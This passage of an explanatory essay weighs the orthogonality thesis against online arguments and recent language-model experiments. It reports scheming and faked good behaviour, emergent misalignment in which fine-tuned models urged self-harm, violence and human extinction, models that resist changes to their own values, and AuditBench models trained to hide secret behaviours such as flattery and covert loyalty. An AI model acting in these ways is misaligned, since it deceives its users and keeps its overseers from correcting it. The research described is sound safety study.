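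Taylor also argues that there may be no fact about which part of an agent is its goal. Suppose an agent thinks the power has a one-half chance of staying on and can't affect whether it does. Plan A makes 10 paperclips if the power stays on and none if it fails. Plan B makes 4 either way. A second agent thinks the power has a two-thirds chance of staying on, but cares half as much about paperclips if it does stay on. Both agents would choose Plan A, although their beliefs and goals differ.

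| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | ½ × 10 = 5 | ½ × 4 + ½ × 4 = 4 |
| Second agent | ⅔ × 5 = 3.33 | ⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × 4 = 2.67 |

The second agent's total is always two thirds of the first's, so they rank all plans the same way. New evidence about the power wouldn't make them disagree, because it would change both agents' odds by the same factor. Taylor reasons that if beliefs change with intelligence, and we can redescribe values as beliefs, we shouldn't expect values to be independent of intelligence.

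She rightly considers this weaker than her argument about consistency. The two agents always behave alike, so the ambiguity about their goals gives us no reason to expect either to stop making paperclips. The argument does show that "goal" can be a loose description of an agent, which matters more for a brain or a neural network than for a machine whose programmer wrote the utility function.

Her example of a mind that doesn't divide neatly is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a betting market among programs. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, and different versions of the method can settle on different probabilities for them. Those probabilities shift as the method makes its beliefs more consistent, but they don't converge on one answer, which is what she means by oblique.

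A commenter replied that the practical lesson is closer to Yudkowsky's than to Land's, because as long as superintelligences don't all end up with the same values, it still matters a great deal which values they have. Taylor agrees that making an AI's judgments match ours is still a potential problem. She also acknowledges that messy human brains don't rule out a superintelligence with a cleanly separate goal.

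### Counting possible goals

People who defend the likelihood claim sometimes argue from the number of possible goals. Only a tiny fraction of them would be good for humans, so an AI that comes out of training with some goal or other probably has a bad one. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked why, without a specific reason to expect success, "should we believe we will hit the target?" A similar thought appears in *The Problem*, in which Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the position of MIRI. According to *The Problem*, "most possible goals an ASI could exhibit would be very bad for us". ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.)

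In 2024 the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized a version of this argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals until it can safely pursue its own. They objected that, by the same reasoning, neural networks would never learn anything useful. Suppose there are 100 pictures, some of which show cats, and a network learns the right answers for 90. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to label the other ten, and only 11 of them get at least nine right. If each were equally likely, the network would have about a 1% chance of doing that well. In practice, trained networks regularly do well on pictures they haven't seen.

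Counting fails here because training doesn't choose among the possible rules at random. The same is true of goals. If there are N_g good goals and N_b bad ones, and training gives each a weight of w_g or w_b, then

$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{N_g w_g}{N_g w_g + N_b w_b}$$

Suppose bad goals outnumber good ones by a million to one. If training favours neither kind, the AI has about a one in a million chance of getting a good goal. If training makes each good goal ten million times as likely as each bad one, the chance is about 91%. We can't tell from the count alone which case is more realistic.

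Defenders answered that Belrose and Pope were counting the wrong things. A network's behaviour depends on the numbers inside it, and far more settings of those numbers may produce a simple rule than a complicated one. Counting these settings could therefore correctly predict that networks learn to recognize cats. This rescues counting as a method, but we now need to know whether good goals are the simple ones that training tends to find, and we can't tell that from the huge number of bad goals.

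Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a separate component for its goal, which training sets to one of many possible goals. If a goal is only a summary of how a system tends to behave, training that shapes behaviour also shapes the goal. Their opponents can reply that a system that behaves well in training may still behave in many different ways later, when it has more power or faces unfamiliar situations.

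The counting argument is useful against someone who assumes good goals are the default, because that person needs to explain how training would select them. But training is the kind of specific reason Miles asks for, and its strength depends on how training works.

### From strange motives to disaster

MIRI argues that AI will surpass human abilities and pursue goals, that these will very likely be the wrong goals, and that this would be lethally dangerous. The orthogonality thesis supports the claim about wrong goals by countering the hope that such an intelligent mind would work out for itself what is worth wanting. But it can't establish that claim, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in the supplement to their 2025 book.

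The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions what comes after that. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he describes the book's central worry that training leaves an AI with a mix of strange drives that happen to produce well-rewarded behaviour, and that these same drives lead it to do something catastrophic when it becomes more powerful or meets situations unlike those in training.

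Carlsmith agrees that strange drives would be a serious problem in an AI that pursued some long-term outcome as hard as it could, because even small flaws in its goal might be disastrous. But he thinks people don't need such an AI, only one that follows instructions safely. For this, the important motives are those that make it refuse to deceive people or seize power when it has the chance. These motives apply to the AI's actions, not to the future it wants, and they don't have to resemble human virtue as long as the AI refuses when it matters.

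He compares an AI with strange motives to image-recognition programs. These programs make some mistakes no human would, which suggests they work in a rather alien way, but they can still be reliable enough to use. He thinks aligning such an AI might be similar.

An image program doesn't search for the pictures that will fool it, however. An AI that plans might search through thousands of possible actions and find a harmful one that its refusals don't quite cover. Carlsmith concedes that his reply doesn't deal with this danger, or with AIs that fake good behaviour. He also accepts that people will find it harder to predict how strange motives apply in new situations. His optimism is mainly about AIs of intermediate ability, which he hopes can help to make later ones safe. He thinks that relying on strange drives to restrain AIs smarter than humans would be extremely dangerous. (Carlsmith later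 joined Anthropic, an AI company, but said in a December 2025 talk based on the essay that he had written it before joining and was speaking only for himself.)

None of this conflicts with the claim that a paperclip maximizer is possible. Such an agent pursues a long-term outcome as hard as it can and has no refusals of its own, so it is the kind of AI Carlsmith thinks people should avoid building.

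### Who accepts what

"Open" in this table covers both authors who are undecided about a claim and those who don't discuss it.

| | Possibility claim | Buildability claim | Strong form | Likelihood claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Accepts | Accepts in principle | Accepts | Accepts |
| Arepo | Accepts tentatively | Open | Open | Open |
| Land | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts in effect, but not for goals like paperclips |
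| lumpenspace | Accepts | Open | Rejects | Open in general; rejects it for goals like paperclips |
| Taylor | Open | Open | Rejects | Open |
| Belrose and Pope | Open | Open | Open | Reject it for scheming |
| Carlsmith | Open | Open | Open | Open, but takes the danger seriously |

Of these authors, only Land rejects the possibility claim.

### Why philosophers seem less divided

One explanation for the contrast with academic philosophy is that people online think more is at stake. Deciding that Brink's amoralist is possible doesn't require anyone to change their plans, but people online usually discuss orthogonality to help them make decisions about careers, donations and laws. Arepo worries that exaggerating the danger of AI takes effort away from other good causes and may encourage warlike and nationalistic feelings. In the discussion of lumpenspace's post, one commenter suspected that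 the underlying subject was whether to pause AI development. When a conclusion matters this much, people who reject it have a reason to attack every premise, including one they might grant in a seminar. This seems to explain much of the intensity of the online argument, but the evidence is a handful of remarks.

The burden of proof is also less clear online. One coherent example shows that something is possible, so philosophers reasonably expect anyone who denies the possibility to find a contradiction in the example. Showing that something is likely takes positive evidence. When people use one name for both claims, a defender can demand that critics prove a paperclip maximizer impossible, and a critic can demand evidence that anyone will build one. Both demands are fair, but they concern different claims. Arepo complicates this by pointing out that many physical laws would have looked wildly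 improbable before their discovery, and that some unknown law might connect intelligence with motivation. That is a reason not to be certain, but it's hard to give it much weight until somebody suggests what the law might be.

Some online writers also seem not to know the older literature. *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, a LessWrong post that drew 293 comments, asks readers how they would persuade "a conservative philosopher who's caught a bad case of moral realism". The joke treats moral realism as the obstacle, but externalist realists can accept the thesis, and philosophers have discussed amoralists for decades. Knowing this would shorten many arguments about whether a superintelligence would discover morality. It would help less with the disputes about selection, program length and training, which Rawls, Parfit and Brink had no reason to consider.

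The contrast between online readers and academic philosophers is only partial. The blogger Adelstein wrote *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* to challenge what he saw as a growing consensus for the thesis in effective altruism, and joked that people there treat it as almost as certain as death and taxes. People who agree with a forum post often have nothing to add, so the comments may exaggerate how divided readers are. Among academic philosophers, Totschnig rejects the thesis, and others dispute neighbouring claims under other names, in papers that might well have started another argument about orthogonality on a forum. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines whether mathematical results about power-seeking bear on how likely an AI catastrophe is. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, accepted by *Philosophical Studies*, argues that an agent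 can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals.

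## What trained AI systems show about goals and ability

Much of the online dispute is about what training does, and researchers can now test parts of it on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing, then train it further using people's judgments of its answers. Both stages adjust the same numbers inside the network, so the same training shapes what the model knows and how it tends to act. Nobody can turn a helpful model into a paperclip model by editing one line of code, which would be enough in the expected-utility design.

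This doesn't threaten the possibility claim, which doesn't depend on any particular design. The buildability claim becomes harder to establish, because developers would have to find training that instils the goal. The strong form becomes partly testable, because if a model's knowledge and dispositions are stored in the same numbers, changing its dispositions might damage its abilities. The likelihood claim depends largely on what else changes in a model when developers train it to do one thing.

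### Narrow training that changes broad conduct

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further, using only code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including instructions for people to electrocute themselves, suggestions to make quick money through violence, and calls for the end of humanity. Researchers call this effect "emergent misalignment" and have since produced it by training models on bad advice, examples of cheating on a task's scoring, and even examples that look harmless individually.

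Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured ability alongside conduct. They gave eight freely downloadable models this kind of further training, known as fine-tuning, on each of 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. They then tested eight kinds of bad conduct, including deception and discrimination, with 3,202 test items, leaving out any on the same subject as the training. Their measure is the rise in bad conduct as a share of the largest rise possible:

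$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

Here r is the rate of bad answers. If r rises from 20% to 60%, Δ is 0.5. The control models scored close to zero, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning in general explains the effect. The ability scores that follow are averages of three tests, which cover knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

| Model | Shift towards bad conduct (Δ) | Change in ability (points) | Change in share of coherent answers (points) |
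|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B behaved much worse after training but did about as well on the ability tests as before, which gives some support to the strong form. The last column weakens that support, because a model that gives confused answers far more often has lost some ability, whatever its test scores. Domingues and colleagues regard the confusion as a side effect of fine-tuning, since it doesn't consistently vary with the change in conduct. Gemma-4-31B is the clearest case because, although its overall shift was small, its deception score rose by 0.425 with almost no loss of ability or coherence.

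*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) found that narrowly trained models answered less consistently than leading chat models. The study asked each model 175 clear questions, 20 times each, and used another AI to sort the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. Leading chat models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. The figure for narrowly trained versions of GPT-4.1 was roughly 1.1 to 2.3 times as high. The model trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities when asked 20 times who it was. Another model, trained on facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" as when asked "Who are you?"

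Most of these models kept their scores on a mathematics test, but the insecure-code model lost 16 points, and a model trained to cheat on scoring lost 20. These two are poor examples of a highly intelligent agent with a bad goal. But crude training may have caused the losses more than the goals did. When Graham and colleagues mixed ordinary data into the training of models with a political slant on economics, the models' coherence returned to normal. The researchers ran only a few such trials, and a political slant is a milder change than a wish to harm people.

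*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. The effect was worse in larger models, whereas Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. In the 2026 study, stopping training early usually prevented the effect while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task. Training therefore risks producing unintended dispositions, but developers can often detect and reduce them.

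Researchers disagree about why training a model on insecure code should lead it to call for human extinction. Some think fine-tuning strengthens a villainous character that the model had already learned to imitate. Others think the model picks up the intent that the examples imply, and still others look to the training process itself. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that they could use a model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training to predict how well-aligned its answers would be afterwards. This suggests that what the model had already learned matters a good deal.

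If the first explanation is right, a system's dispositions are linked because they appear together in human writing, and a developer who changes one may change several others. Goals in such a system would vary less freely than they do on Bostrom's graph, and Taylor's "oblique" line may describe it better. But the linked dispositions can shift towards malice without much change in measured ability, so the link doesn't support the idea that ability brings good goals.

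### Whether preferences become more coherent

Giving malicious answers is different from having a final goal. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for something closer to one, a consistent ranking of outcomes. They used 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and made 23 language models choose between pairs of them. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with some random variation:

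$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

The left side is the probability that the model chooses x over y. Each μ is an outcome's average utility, each σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ uses the bell curve to turn the result into a probability. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose x about 84% of the time. When the formula predicts a model's choices well, the model is choosing as if from a single ranking of outcomes.

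The formula was a better fit for more capable models. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes gave circular preferences, compared with 25% if the choices were made by coin flip.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than a middle-class American's. More capable models were generally more opposed to coercive power, but also to changes in their own values.

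The models' preferences also became more alike as ability increased. A critic of the orthogonality thesis might take this as evidence that intelligence leads to particular goals. Mazeika and colleagues suspect instead that the preferences converge because developers train the models on much the same text. They also changed the preferences of a small Llama model by fine-tuning it to match the choices of a simulated assembly of American citizens. Its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, while the rate at which it picked its own top-ranked outcome in open-ended questions fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. The second figure measures whether the model acts on its preferences and is a poor guide to whether it kept its general ability.

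Critics doubt that the rankings represent values at all. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of lives but added a neutral option, and GPT-4o consistently valued lives in all countries equally. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models and found that when neutral answers were allowed, they made up 48% to 100% of stated preferences. Forcing a choice can therefore produce a preference where the model would otherwise express none.

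In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a harder test. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other statements. A model passed a comparison only if it chose each better version at least as often as every worse one.

| Model | Passed without reasoning first | Passed with reasoning |
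|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Seven different scores in random order would pass this test only about once in 5,000 attempts. These preferences clearly have structure, but the largest model wasn't the most coherent, and time to reason improved coherence more than size did.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) is the strongest challenge to the view that these rankings reveal final goals. Zhou and Ackerman fitted rankings for seven models and correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, translations and other texts for a competition, telling them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if they won. AI judges that didn't know which outcome was at stake chose the text written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of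 the time, no better than chance. When the prompt simply urged the model to do its best, its text won 76.8% of the time.

A paperclip maximizer would write a better essay if doing so led to more paperclips. These models could write better when asked, but didn't do so for the outcomes they had ranked highly. Some measured preferences are more closely tied to behavior. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred preferences from models' choices between actions with uncertain results, and these inferred preferences described the models' later actions much better than their stated preferences did.

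It is also unclear whether ability makes models more coherent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated consistent errors from random ones. The random share grew as models reasoned for longer, and in several settings it was greater in larger models. Graham and colleagues reanalysed the same data and found the opposite trend on most conventional measures of consistency. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) adds that developers increasingly train models to be consistent. Even a steady rise in coherence might therefore come from this training rather than from greater ability.

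### Models trained to have odd objectives

Some researchers give a model a strange objective on purpose. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained one to exploit the supposed biases of the software that scores AI answers, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate. They then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They used two methods to train in each behaviour and two to stop the model from admitting to it, which made 56 models. All 56 showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its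 attempts, and the best additional tool raised this to 58.0%.

These models could still hold long conversations without revealing their trained behaviour. For one training method, Sheshadri and colleagues mixed 3,000 demonstrations of the behaviour with 3,000 ordinary conversations to keep the model otherwise normal, and they checked separately whether it had become worse at following instructions. But they built the models to test detection methods, not to find out whether a model with an odd objective plans as well as one without, so the support for the strong form is weak.

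The objectives are also modest. Unlike a paperclip maximizer, a model that flatters people still has all its other dispositions. Each model was also playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, so the objective may belong to the role rather than to the model. Researchers call such deliberately flawed systems "model organisms", after laboratory mice. *How to train your model organism* (2026) warns that what researchers find inside these systems can depend strongly and unpredictably on the training method.

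### Heylighen's case that intelligence needs values

All these experiments assume that someone can change a capable system's values and see what happens. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that real intelligence can't be separated from values in this way:

1. Living things have to keep themselves alive. Evolution gave them signals, such as pain and bitter tastes, that steer them away from harm before it kills them.
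2. Perception and reasoning evolved to notice what matters for survival, so an animal's knowledge already reflects its values.
3. Any intelligence needs guidance of this kind, because it can't examine every possibility. With 30 moves available at each of 60 turns, a chess game could go about 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways.
4. Language models get their guidance from human writing, from which they learn values together with facts.
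5. An agent forced to maximize one quantity would lose this guidance and drown in possibilities.

He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, and that a paperclip maximizer able to defeat humanity is astronomically unlikely.

The first two steps of Heylighen's argument are about organisms, and he stresses that AI isn't an organism because it doesn't maintain itself and has no drive to survive. His argument therefore applies to machines only through the other three steps.

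Step 3 is right that an agent needs some way to ignore most possibilities, but whatever guides that choice doesn't have to be humane or varied. Chess programs beat every human player while examining a tiny fraction of those 4 × 10⁸⁸ games. They estimate how likely each position is to lead to a win, and all those estimates serve a single goal. A paperclip agent could likewise learn which situations tend to lead to more paperclips.

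Heylighen might answer that chess is a closed world, while the obstacles to making paperclips, from termites to sunspots, are endless. The obstacles to curing a disease are endless too, but people handle the likely ones and correct their mistakes, and a machine with a worthless goal could do the same. He has refuted only exhaustive optimization, which no real agent could carry out for any goal.

His point about flexibility is more promising. People have competing concerns that limit each other, and a neglected one can take over when circumstances change. If a mind with a single final goal couldn't match this flexibility, the strong form of the orthogonality thesis would be false. The maximizer could pursue many subgoals and switch between them, but nobody has tested whether that would work as well.

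The fourth step is partly true of today's models. Heylighen says that a language model asked to maximize paperclip production would never propose using human flesh, because nothing it has learned makes that a plausible answer. Emergent misalignment is a good reason to doubt that it never would, because the models that recommended violence had also learned from human writing, which depicts villains as well as decent people.

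At the end of the paper, Heylighen allows that AI agents selected for their ability to grow and reproduce by themselves could evolve values that conflict with ours. So intelligence may require some values without requiring human ones, and a defender of the orthogonality thesis can accept that. But agents selected this way would probably value their own reproduction, which is closer to what Land predicts than to maximizing paperclips.

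### Correlation in training and necessity

Language models might learn human values and general skills together because the same texts contain both. Similarly, people educated in France tend to know both algebra and French, though algebra does not require French. The more a model learns from those texts, the more it may acquire of both values and skills, even if neither depends on the other. This could explain the convergence that Mazeika and colleagues found and the decent answers that Heylighen relies on.

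To separate the two possibilities, researchers would have to train equally capable models from scratch on material with very different values. The experiments described here change models that have already gained their abilities from human writing. At best, they show that a model can keep its abilities when its disposition changes. They do not show whether a model could have gained those abilities with the odd disposition from the start.

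It is enough for the possibility claim that a mind can keep its intelligence when its goal changes. A highly intelligent mind that learned everything it knows while it cared about people, and then came to want only paperclips without losing its intelligence, would still combine high intelligence with that goal. A laboratory could try to build such a mind in that order. The harder problem is extrapolation, because a few points on three tests are weak evidence about minds far more capable than ours, or about whether the new goal would last once the agent could examine and change itself.

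### Why no current system is a paperclip maximizer

*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) describes an attempt to get a model to behave like a paperclip maximizer. The prompt was written as if by a superintelligence with robot bodies that had to make as many paperclips as possible and was asking what to do. The model recommended using reasonable resources rather than taking control of the world's economy. It gave similar answers even when prompts claimed that refusing would endanger humanity. The paper suggests that this may be a problem for the orthogonality thesis, but says the result doesn't prove the paperclip scenario impossible.

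This result poses little problem for the thesis, because a request in a prompt isn't a final goal. The model's existing dispositions affect how it responds to the request, as an employee's would. But the result does count against the popular version of the paperclip story, in which a machine ruins the world by taking an order too literally.

No existing model has making paperclips or baking bread as its only goal. Developers want products that can do many things and have no reason to spend large sums on a powerful system with a single useless goal. The absence of paperclip maximizers is therefore almost no evidence about whether one is possible.

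These experiments are slightly better evidence about what present training methods tend to produce. Today's models have many dispositions that vary with the situation, and when training has gone wrong, it has produced a confused or malicious assistant, closer to the tangle of drives Carlsmith describes than to a maximizer. But most of the experiments tested answers to short prompts, and a system trained to pursue long-term outcomes on its own for months might develop quite different goals.
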